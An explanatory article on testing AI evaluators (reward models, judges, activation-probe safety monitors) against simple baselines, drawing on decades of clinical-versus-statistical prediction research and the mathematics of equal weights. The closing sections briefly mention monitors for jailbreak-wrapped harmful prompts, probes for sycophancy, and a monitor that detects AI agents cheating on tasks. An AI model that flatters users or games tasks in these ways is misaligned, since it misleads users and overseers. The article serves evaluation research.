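# Simple baselines as a test of whether complex AI evaluators add value

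## What decades of comparisons between experts and simple formulas found

AI evaluators are systems that score AI models or the text they produce. Developers use them to compare models before release, to decide which answers to reward in training and to pick out conversations that a person should look at. An evaluator usually comes with a measure of its performance, such as how often it agrees with human raters. Anyone who buys or relies on one also needs to know how well a much simpler method would have done on the same cases. A deliberately simple method used for this comparison is called a baseline. If counting words gives the same answers as the evaluator, the evaluator adds nothing. Its added value is how much better the results are when it is used with the baselines than when the baselines are used alone.

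Evaluators come in several kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A reward model is trained on people's preferences to score responses, and developers usually use its scores to train another model. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. A monitor watches a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags cases for action or review. Some monitors read only text. Others read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text, often with a linear probe. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold.

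Researchers evaluate each of these methods by fitting it on some cases and testing it on others, called held-out data, because a method can look excellent on cases it has already seen. Suppose the held-out data consist of ten outputs, two of them harmful. A monitor gives the harmful outputs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, gives one harmless output 0.6, and scores the other seven below 0.3. With the alarm threshold set at 0.5, it flags one of the two harmful outputs, a hit rate of 50 percent, and one of the eight harmless outputs, a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent. Both rates change when the threshold moves. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The ten outputs form 16 pairs of one harmful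 and one harmless case, and the monitor ranks 15 of them correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.94.

The monitor also classifies eight of the ten outputs correctly, but so would a rule that never flags anything. If ranking the outputs by length also put 15 of the 16 pairs in the right order, the 0.94 would be no evidence that the monitor recognises harm rather than length. Social scientists started making such comparisons in the 1920s, with human experts in place of the evaluator.

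### Meehl's comparison of clinicians and equations

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, defined the comparison in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether forecasts about a person are more accurate when an expert weighs the evidence informally or when a fixed rule turns it into a prediction. The rule might be a regression equation, a table of past rates or a simple tally, and a clerk can apply it. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's comparison was narrow. The question must have a small number of possible answers, the evidence must be in a form that a rule can use, and the winner is whoever does better on average. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

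Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better, according to passages from his book quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie because its test statistics were inflated.

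The earliest study was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men released from Illinois prisons, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Pollock quotes figures comparing this tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When predicting success, the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and the tally 76 percent. When predicting failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, and the tally 69 percent. Recht gives the tally 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure, using a cut-off of ten favourable factors, so the size of its advantage is less certain than the direction. The psychiatrists could also skip doubtful cases, while the tally covered everyone.

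Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts a larger advantage in information. A clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen by putting two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation that Sarbin had fitted on earlier students. University counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, further aptitude tests, interest and personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The equation's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, compared with .35 and .69 for the counsellors' predictions (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one).

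Meehl was cautious about how much to conclude from this. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their equations on the same cases they had fitted them to, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. However, about half of the equations with several variables used weights that someone had simply judged to be reasonable, and these equations still did well.

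### Dawes and the even cruder formulas

The psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), asked how crude a formula could be before experts outperformed it. A linear model multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model proper if its weights give the best possible fit to the outcome, as in ordinary regression. An improper model's weights are chosen another way. They may be equal, based on intuition, or random numbers with only the plus or minus sign chosen sensibly. The variables first have to be on a common scale, since adding a raw exam score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would be meaningless.

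Dawes ran one test in his own department at the University of Oregon, where the faculty had rated 111 graduate students. He tried to predict the ratings from exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Predictions made with regression weights correlated .38 with the ratings of held-out students, and those made with equal weights correlated .48. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only .19 with the later faculty ratings, although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 of the students.

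Dawes listed this result with four others that he and Bernard Corrigan had collected. The figures are correlations with the true outcome. The "model of the judge" is a linear model fitted to a judge's predictions instead of to the outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on held-out cases | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
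| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row, and they beat held-out regression in three of the four rows that have a figure for it. They do this well because small errors in the weights change the ranking of cases very little. The exception is psychiatric diagnosis, where regression scored .46 and equal weights scored .34. Regression had 861 patients to learn from in that study, compared with 90 students in the two studies of grades.

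The table is weaker evidence about experts than its fame suggests, because the judges of student grades were graduate students and the people who valued ellipses were subjects in an experiment. The diagnosis study did use experts. Of its 29 clinical psychologists, five beat equal weights and none beat the regression. Dawes describes another fair test, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly, and only nine of the officers did better than that.

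Dawes's best-known example began when a physician in a bar asked whether such a model could predict how well he and his wife got along. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In data on 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did. With 27 new participants in Oregon, the difference between the two rates correlated .40 with self-rated happiness, though neither rate was a significant predictor alone. A study of 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of .81, but those couples rated their marriages after weeks of counting both activities, which may have influenced their ratings. The samples are small, but they support the idea that the difference between two obvious variables can carry real information about something people find complicated.

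Dawes thought that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Meehl had reported a similar case in which skilled readers of interview notes rated particular factors well enough for a rough index to work, but their own overall predictions were worthless. Even a crude formula therefore contains some expertise, because somebody used knowledge to pick its variables, as Harford (2026) observes in *The surprising power of simple predictions*.

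### The count of 136 studies

William Grove and colleagues later gathered the English-language studies since the 1920s comparing human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour. They published the full meta-analysis in 2000, after Grove and Meehl had reported its main results. It covered 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The researchers counted one method as better only if the gap was at least roughly that between 50 and 60 percent correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. By that rule, the formulas did better in 64 studies, tied in 64 and did worse in 8. Recht reports almost the same split from the 2000 paper (46 percent wins, 48 percent ties and just under 6 percent losses) and adds that when formulas were better, they were more often far better. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52 percent of 48 predictions favoured the formula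 and 10 percent the clinician.

Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas where clinicians do better than formulas, but could not. The eight comparisons in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians with more experience or training did not do much better than those with less.

Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and when two methods are equally accurate, the cheaper one is the better choice. Grove and Meehl count ties in favor of the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But their paper also includes an example in which the clinician was cheaper. A commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour needed 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the test. An AI judge nearly always costs more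 than a word count, so if the two tie, the word count is usually the better choice.

Recht argues that the scoring almost guarantees the formulas' success. Group together all the people with the same record x, let n_x be their number out of N people in all, and let q_x be the share of them for whom the outcome happens. If everyone with record x gets the prediction p(x), and S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, then the average penalty is

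Σ_x (n_x / N) · [ q_x · S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) · S(p(x), 0) ].

The bracket depends on the people in a group only through the rate q_x. With the squared penalty (p − y)², for instance, the best prediction is q_x. When predictions are judged on average, nobody who sees only the record can do better than someone who knows the rates, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate them as long as the future resembles the past. This does not explain why even badly chosen weights work, and it does not cover an expert who knows something that is missing from the record.

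### The broken leg

Clinicians have often objected that real cases are full of rare, decisive facts, so an expert should be free to overrule the formula. Meehl gave an example of such a fact. An actuarial table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, but the table doesn't take it into account.

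Meehl accepted that people can notice such things. He proposed recording the cases where the expert claims an exception and counting how often the expert is right. The existing studies come close to this. In most of the 136, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. If experts were good at spotting broken legs, they should have beaten the formula far more than eight times.

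Meehl cites a study by Melton that more directly measured what experts add to a formula. Fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 new students for up to an hour each and predicted their grades. Even when the counsellors knew the formula's prediction, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that the counsellors made the predictions worse, but there is no sign that they improved them.

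The studies suggest that experts see too many exceptions, but they do not show that an expert should ignore a decisive fact. The extra material was mostly interviews, questionnaires and general impressions, which are much less decisive than a leg in plaster. Decisive facts are rare by definition, so they hardly change an average over several hundred cases, but they may still matter a great deal if the errors involved are serious. Dawes mentions a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that gave up a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though nobody had found a clinician who could beat it overall.

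Defenders of a complex AI evaluator can raise the same objection. A judge that reads a whole answer might catch the one false sentence that ruins it, which a word count would miss. Meehl's remedy also applies here. It means looking at the cases where the judge and the baseline disagree and counting how often each is right.

### Simple formulas against complex ones

People often merge two findings from this literature, that formulas beat human experts and that simple formulas do about as well as complicated ones. Either could be true without the other, and the diagnosis study supports only the first. The clinicians averaged .28, equal weights .34 and regression .46, so both formulas beat the clinicians, but the choice of weights still mattered. Grove and Meehl found the same pattern across their whole collection, where weighted formulas did best and unweighted sums less well.

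The distinction matters because an AI evaluator is a mechanical procedure in Meehl's sense, or nearly one. The finding that formulas outperformed clinicians therefore doesn't count against it, and might even favour it over human raters. A prompted judge that forms an overall impression could conceivably share clinicians' weakness at combining evidence, but studies of people cannot establish that. Comparisons of complex statistical models with simple ones are the relevant evidence, and their results are more mixed.

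The best-known case is the prediction of reoffending, for which American courts use a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the two features as age and total number of previous convictions. Dressel and Farid also had 400 amateurs, recruited online, make predictions from short descriptions of defendants. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, which also seems to contradict Meehl's result.

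Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found similar results, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. In three other sets of cases, people did worse than the algorithm. The original design had helped participants by showing them only five relevant facts and telling them after each guess whether they were right. When the task was to predict violent reoffending, which only 11 percent of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent and people without it 60 percent.

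But predicting that nobody will reoffend is also 89 percent accurate, so by that measure a widely sold risk tool was no better than making the same prediction for everyone. Accuracy is the wrong measure for such a rare outcome, though, so this doesn't mean the tool had learned nothing. Lin and colleagues found differences when they looked at how well each method ranked people by risk. They gave both the participants and a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. In a group where 9 percent later returned to prison, the half that the regression ranked as riskiest contained 80 percent of those who did. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R, an established risk tool, and 58 percent for the participants, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking without visibly improving its accuracy, and they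 helped the participants little on either measure. So two features can match 137 on one dataset while other information is still useful on another.

In a broader test, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams rich data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows children from birth, and asked them to predict six life outcomes using any method. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting, which suggests that some families' outcomes were hard for every team to predict. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in a long-running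 study to learn where the unpredictability comes from.

A tie like this may reflect how predictable the outcome is more than how good the methods are. If the events that shape a person's life are missing from the data or have not happened yet, every method faces the same limit on accuracy. Dawes had made this point to a dean who complained that a formula correlating .4 with later success was hardly better than a committee at .2, since "twice nothing is nothing". The formula accounted for 16 percent of the variance and the committee for 4, and nobody had shown that the 84 percent the formula left unexplained was predictable.

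In a recent biology study, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter particular genes. Five were foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on data from single cells. The deep learning models did not outperform the simple baselines. One baseline, according to a commentary on PREreview, predicts that nothing changes. Another predicts the effect of altering two genes by adding up their separate effects.

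*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes that result mostly to how researchers had scored the models. It covers 14 datasets and 13 measures and checks each measure with a positive control, a prediction that ought to score well. Common measures such as mean squared error often failed the check. On the measures that passed, deep learning beat the no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one too. The dispute is not over. As with COMPAS, a complex method can tie with a crude one because it has learned nothing more, or because the score is too coarse to show what it has learned.

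The clearest wins for complex methods come from forecasting competitions, and they are recent. In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 time series, every pure machine-learning entry did worse than a simple average of three standard smoothing methods. The winner combined smoothing with a neural network. Two years later, in the M5 competition on Walmart's sales, entries built on decision trees took the top places, and the winner beat the organisers' best statistical benchmark by more than 20 percent. Fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark, though most had access to the same software as the winner. Teams in M5 could learn from data on thousands of related products, along with prices and holidays. Investors have much less data to learn from, and Harford cites an estimate that they would need about 500 years of it to reliably beat an equal split across 50 assets.

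## Why crude weights lose little accuracy, and when they lose a lot

Equal weights can match fitted ones because accuracy changes very little when weights move a short way from their best values, and because weights fitted to a limited sample contain errors. A small example shows the size of both effects, and changing its numbers shows when crude weights stop working.

### Accuracy near the best weights

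Suppose someone wants to predict how highly people will rate an answer, using one score for its completeness and another for its clarity. All three variables are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Completeness correlates 0.5 with the rating, clarity correlates 0.3, and the two scores are uncorrelated with each other. The best weights are then the correlations themselves, which makes the best prediction 0.5 × completeness + 0.3 × clarity. Its squared correlation with the rating, R², is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, so its correlation is 0.583. Simply adding the two scores gives a correlation of

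(0.5 + 0.3) / √2 = 0.566,

where √2 is the standard deviation of the sum. The best rule gives completeness two-thirds more weight than clarity, but ignoring that costs less than 0.02 of correlation.

Crude weights lose little accuracy because the added error grows with the square of the mistake in each weight. For uncorrelated predictors with best weights β_i, using weights a_i instead raises the mean squared error by Σ(β_i − a_i)². The best equal weights in the example are 0.4 and 0.4. Each is off by 0.1, so the squared error rises by 0.01 + 0.01, from 0.66 to 0.68. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) gives a case with a much larger mistake. If a single predictor correlates .71 with the outcome and someone misjudges the correlation by .3, the squared error rises only from .50 to about .60. Dawes called this a flat maximum, borrowing the term from von Winterfeldt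 and Edwards.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, turned the idea into a theorem about k uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are uniformly distributed between .25 and .75. Wainer calculated that giving every predictor a weight of .5 instead would lose, on average, k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The calculation omits the density of the uniform distribution, and the correct figure is k/48, or about 4 percent for two predictors. That is still small, but the theorem depends on restrictive assumptions. It excludes useless predictors, and its predictors are so strong that four of them would, on average, explain more than 100 percent of the variance.

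Weights usually matter even less when the predictors are positively correlated, because such predictors carry overlapping information. Einhorn and Hogarth calculated in 1975 how low the correlation between an equally weighted sum and the best-weighted one could fall. Hand (2006) shows in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the correlation between an equally weighted sum and any other sum without negative weights is at least the smallest row average in the predictors' correlation matrix. For three predictors that all correlate 0.8 with each other, this minimum is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87.

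The flat maximum also led Dawes to change his mind about why a linear model fitted to a judge's predictions does better than the judge. Random weights with sensible signs did about as well as the fitted ones, and he wrote that he had been wrong to think the model worked by extracting the judge's valid principles and leaving out the inconsistency. Equal weights had to do better than the average set of random weights, because an equally weighted sum is in effect the average of all the random sums, and averaging predictions that are each somewhat right cancels some of their errors.

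### Errors in fitted weights

In practice nobody knows the best weights, and someone has to estimate them from past cases. Each estimate picks up some of the noise in those cases and carries it into every new prediction. With k fitted slopes (weights estimated from the data) and n past cases, the expected squared error on a new case is about

(1 − R²)(1 + k/n),

a result that *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) derives. R² here is what the rule would achieve if its weights were known perfectly.

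In the example, before accounting for estimation, the fitted rule has an error of 0.66 and the equal-weights rule has an error of 0.68. The fitted rule has two slopes to estimate. The equal-weights rule has only one, which converts the sum of the scores into a predicted rating. After accounting for estimation, the two errors are equal when 0.66(1 + 2/n) = 0.68(1 + 1/n), which gives n = 32. With fewer than 32 past cases, equal weights predict better on average, even though they are not the best weights.

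The formula slightly favours fitted weights because it assumes that new cases have the same predictor values as the old ones. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that the error is never lower when the predictor values are also new. For normally distributed predictors, *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) gives the exact factor as 1 + k/(n − k − 1), which moves the crossover from 32 cases to 36.

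These numbers are consistent with a rule of thumb that Dawes took from simulations, in which fitted weights needed as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights on new data. They also help explain why regression beat equal weights in the diagnosis study, which had about 78 patients per predictor, but not in the studies of student grades, which had nine students per predictor.

More generally, let Δ be the increase in squared error from using equal weights when the best weights are known. With the approximate formula, fitted weights overtake equal weights at

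n = (k − 1)(1 − R²)/Δ − 1.

Estimated weights need more cases to overtake equal weights when there are more weights to estimate or the outcome is noisier, and fewer when equal weights lose more accuracy. With ten predictors and the same noise and loss as in the example, the crossover would come at 296 cases.

Researchers disagreed about whether to use equal weights with a large sample. Einhorn and Hogarth did not support them when there was enough data to show that the true weights differed. Wainer argued that even perfectly known weights would improve little on equal ones, and that a few extreme cases can pull fitted weights far from their true values but don't affect weights that aren't fitted to data. In the example with a thousand cases, fitted weights had lower squared error, as Einhorn and Hogarth would expect, but the difference was only 0.02, which fits Wainer's argument. Whether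 a gain of that size is worth having depends on how serious the errors are.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weights do much worse if one predictor is useless. Suppose completeness correlates 0.6 with the rating and clarity doesn't correlate with it at all. The best rule uses only completeness and has a correlation of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.6/√2 = 0.42, because clarity adds as much variance to the sum as completeness does but no information. The table gives the expected squared error on new cases for both versions of the example, using the approximate formula.

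| Past cases | Correlations 0.5 and 0.3: fitted weights | Correlations 0.5 and 0.3: equal weights | Correlations 0.6 and 0: fitted weights | Correlations 0.6 and 0: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.902 |
| 20 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.861 |
| 32 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.821 |

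When clarity is useless, fitted weights predict better than equal weights with as few as ten cases. Completeness alone would predict as well as the best weights, so the problem here is the choice of variables. Dawes ended his 1972 paper by asking how weak a variable has to be before adding it with equal weight does harm. For two uncorrelated predictors, the weaker one's correlation with the outcome has to be at least 0.41 times the stronger one's. If completeness correlates 0.5 with the rating, clarity has to correlate at least 0.21 to be worth adding with equal weight.

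Adding irrelevant variables can greatly reduce accuracy. If nine useless predictors join one that correlates 0.6 with the outcome, the correlation of the sum falls to 0.6/√10, or 0.19. A commenter on the forum post *The robust beauty of improper linear models* argued that irrelevant variables do little damage because with random signs they cancel out on average, but they do not cancel in each individual case. A wrong sign does more damage than a useless predictor. If someone subtracts clarity in the original example, believing that it lowers ratings, the correlation drops from 0.566 to (0.5 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.14.

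Crude weights can lose a lot of accuracy when the predictors are negatively correlated, even if every weight has the right sign. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that such correlations are normal when people choose between good options. People discard any option that is worse than another in every respect, and among the options that remain, more of one good attribute usually means less of another. If two attributes correlate −.93 and their true weights are .75 and .25, equal weights capture only 12.4 percent of the variance in the true evaluations.

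McClelland and Dawes used the same case to argue opposite points. Officials in Denver could not agree how to weigh a police bullet's stopping power against the injuries it causes. Two researchers gave the considerations equal weight and found a bullet that everyone accepted, which Dawes counted as a success for equal weights. McClelland pointed out that the desirable qualities had a correlation of −.98 with each other, so slightly different weights could have picked a different bullet. An AI evaluator may face the same problem when it compares two good answers, one fuller and the other shorter.

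Interactions between predictors reduce the accuracy of a weighted sum most when they reverse the direction of an effect. A weighted sum is a good approximation as long as increasing a predictor always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the other predictors. That is why equal weights did so well on the ellipses in Dawes's table, even though each ellipse's value came from multiplying pairs of features. The effect of a chatbot's refusal does reverse, because refusing is the right reply to a harmful request and the wrong reply to a harmless one. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and the chatbot refuses half of each kind. Then neither the harmfulness of the request nor the presence of a refusal correlates with the quality of the reply, so a weighted sum of the two can't predict quality, while a rule that uses their combination is always right.

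More flexible methods can learn such combinations if they have enough data, but the gain is often small. Hand compared an early linear classifier with the best published result on each of ten datasets. The linear method always achieved at least 85 percent of the best method's improvement over guessing the most common class. But on one dataset its error rate was 8.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the best method. A safety monitor that made about six times as many errors would be much worse, even if it achieved most of the possible improvement.

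Hand also argued that the extra accuracy of complex methods is the part most likely to disappear when new data differ from the data used for fitting (distribution shift). He fitted a linear classifier and a more complex decision tree to data on a British bank's early customers to predict who would default on a loan. The tree was better at first, but its lead had begun to shrink by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have had the repayment results needed to build either model at roughly that point. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers often oversell new methods but replied that some can still be important advances.

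### From chosen variables to raw text

All these results are about how to combine variables that somebody has already chosen. Dawes and Corrigan concluded in 1974 that the trick was to know which variables to look at and then how to add them up, and the results cover only the second step. Another comment on the forum post gives the example of predicting who survived the Titanic. A weighted sum can't use a list of names, but a data scientist can work out each passenger's sex from the name, and sex strongly predicts survival.

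The closest modern equivalent of Dawes's rules is a language model judge that uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria for a good answer. The model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a simple formula combines the results. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the model's decisions fixed and changed only the formula. Replacing a sum weighted by importance with other formulas changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.3 percentage points. Better criteria made more difference. Across six benchmarks, their method of building a rubric beat criteria written from the question alone by up to 7 points, although it was slightly worse on one.

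*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of weighting. In one example, an answer that names the wrong capital of France wins under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's method asks a language model which criterion in each pair matters more and turns the replies into weights. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights on six benchmarks, though the researchers chose two settings separately for each benchmark, which may have helped the method. Asking the model for the weights directly raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and lowered it on two benchmarks.

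The differences can be larger when the scores serve as training rewards. On a test that adjusts for length, a small model's win rate rose from 16.7 to 19.1 percent after training with equal weights, and to 23.5 percent with Yang and colleagues' weights. A stronger model reached 43.7 percent with equal weights and 46.4 percent with theirs.

Putting a judge's scores on a common scale, as Dawes required, can also be difficult. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each criterion by how much more likely the judge was to answer "yes" than "no". The score gap between answers that met a criterion and answers that did not varied a lot across criteria, so a plain sum gave some criteria much more influence than others. But when the researchers used the true labels to equalise the gaps, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3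 to 70.3 percent on one dataset, partly because the adjustment magnified the noise in criteria with a small gap.

A judge without a rubric, or a monitor that reads raw text, has to find the relevant features as well as combine them. The flat maximum does not cover finding features, because it compares different weights on the same variables, and a judge may use information that no word count or length measure contains. The k/n formula also does not apply directly, because it is for ordinary regression with more cases than slopes, and a language model learns most of its parameters from text other than the labelled cases in the test.

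The old results are therefore a good reason to compare an AI evaluator with something crude, but they cannot predict which will win.

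## Choosing the baselines and measuring what an evaluator adds to them

The right baseline depends on what advantage developers claim for the evaluator. They might claim that it is more accurate than existing methods, provides information those methods don't, costs less, handles distribution shift better, or works without labelled examples. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to another. For example, a classifier trained on ten thousand labels can be more accurate than a new monitor, but someone who has no labels couldn't train it.

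If an evaluator is supposed to be more accurate, it has to beat the best simple method that someone could build from the same data. If it is supposed to contain new information, combining it with everything already available has to work better than using what was already available alone. If it is supposed to cost less, the natural comparison is with the expensive method it would replace. A tie is then a success, provided that no method cheaper than the evaluator also ties.

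Testing a claim about distribution shift requires a baseline trained on the same ordinary cases as the evaluator and tested on the same altered ones. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* for Latent Guard, a monitor that uses activations to detect harmful prompts. They tested it on requests that were reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training). A classifier based on word counts ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models they tried. A method that needs no labels should be compared with baselines that also need none, such as length or a single question to a language model.

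### Eight baselines and what a tie with each one means

The table lists eight baselines, roughly in order of how much information they use. A word-count classifier turns each text into a list of word frequencies, scales down those of words that occur in most texts (TF-IDF), and learns one weight per word. A sentence-embedding classifier learns one weight for each of several hundred numbers that a small general-purpose language model produces to represent the meaning of the whole text.

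| Baseline | How it works | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Gives every case the same answer | On this measure, the evaluator has not shown that it can tell cases apart |
| Shuffled labels | Trains the same method after assigning the training labels at random | The score could be the result of chance |
| Length | Ranks texts by their number of words or characters | The evaluator may be measuring length |
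| Metadata | Uses facts such as a text's source or date, but not its content | The evaluator may be recognising where a case came from |
| Word-count classifier | Learns one weight per word | Vocabulary is enough to do well on this test |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Learns weights on an off-the-shelf summary of meaning | The text's general meaning is enough, and access to activations has no demonstrated benefit |
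| One plain prompt | Asks a general language model once | Special training, rubrics or repeated judging have no demonstrated benefit |
| The monitored model's own behaviour | Uses the model's refusals, answers or confidence | The monitor detects no more than the model's behaviour already reveals |

Running several of these baselines shows where a score comes from. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes probes that classified texts as one of ten emotions. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6 percent. A word-count classifier reached 54.6 percent and the best probe 63.6 percent. The best probe therefore beat chance by almost 54 points, but it beat the word-count classifier by only 9.

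Shuffled labels are most useful when the dataset is small and the method has many weights to fit. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes one analysis in which a probe used recordings of brain activity to distinguish two kinds of dementia, with an AUROC of 0.67 (0.5 is chance). With shuffled labels the average was 0.517, but the results varied so much (a standard deviation of about 0.11) that chance could plausibly explain the 0.67 (p = 0.099). A probe that passes this check depends on the real labels in some way, but it may still be using length or metadata.

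The strongest text baseline is hard to predict. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, words with adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and the number of characters alone. The character sequences were best at recognising unsafe prompts, so they became the baseline for the probes. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a classifier on 14 surface statistics, such as punctuation and sentence length, and a probe on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes anything. If a probe on later activations only matches the one on input embeddings, the result gives no evidence that the network's processing helped.

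An evaluator can beat a word-count classifier using only information in the text, because the classifier ignores most of the word order. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for Gemma, and the gap was 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. The paper interprets the Llama gap as a sign that the activations contain something beyond the text, but a stronger classifier might close that gap using the same text.

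### Making the comparison fair

The evaluator and the baselines should learn from the same training cases. Mishra and colleagues trained their word-count and sentence-embedding classifiers on the same rows as their probes, so any difference between the probes and the embedding classifiers had to come from the representation. This is impossible with a ready-made evaluator whose developers trained it on their own data. Such an evaluator can still be the best product to buy, but if it beats a baseline, the reason may be that it had more training examples, not that its method is better.

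The baselines should also get as much tuning as the evaluator. If someone tries 20 versions of a monitor and reports the best score, that score will usually be partly luck. If all 20 are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score will be about 0.019 too high on average. Trying 20 versions of the baseline would remove most of this advantage, and choosing each version on separate validation data would remove the bias from both scores.

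All cases from the same task have to go in either the training data or the test data, not both. Suppose a monitor looks for cheating by AI agents, and some tasks are much easier to cheat on than others. If attempts at the same task appear in both sets, the monitor can score well by recognising the task instead of detecting cheating. The same problem arises with several answers to one prompt or several passages from one story.

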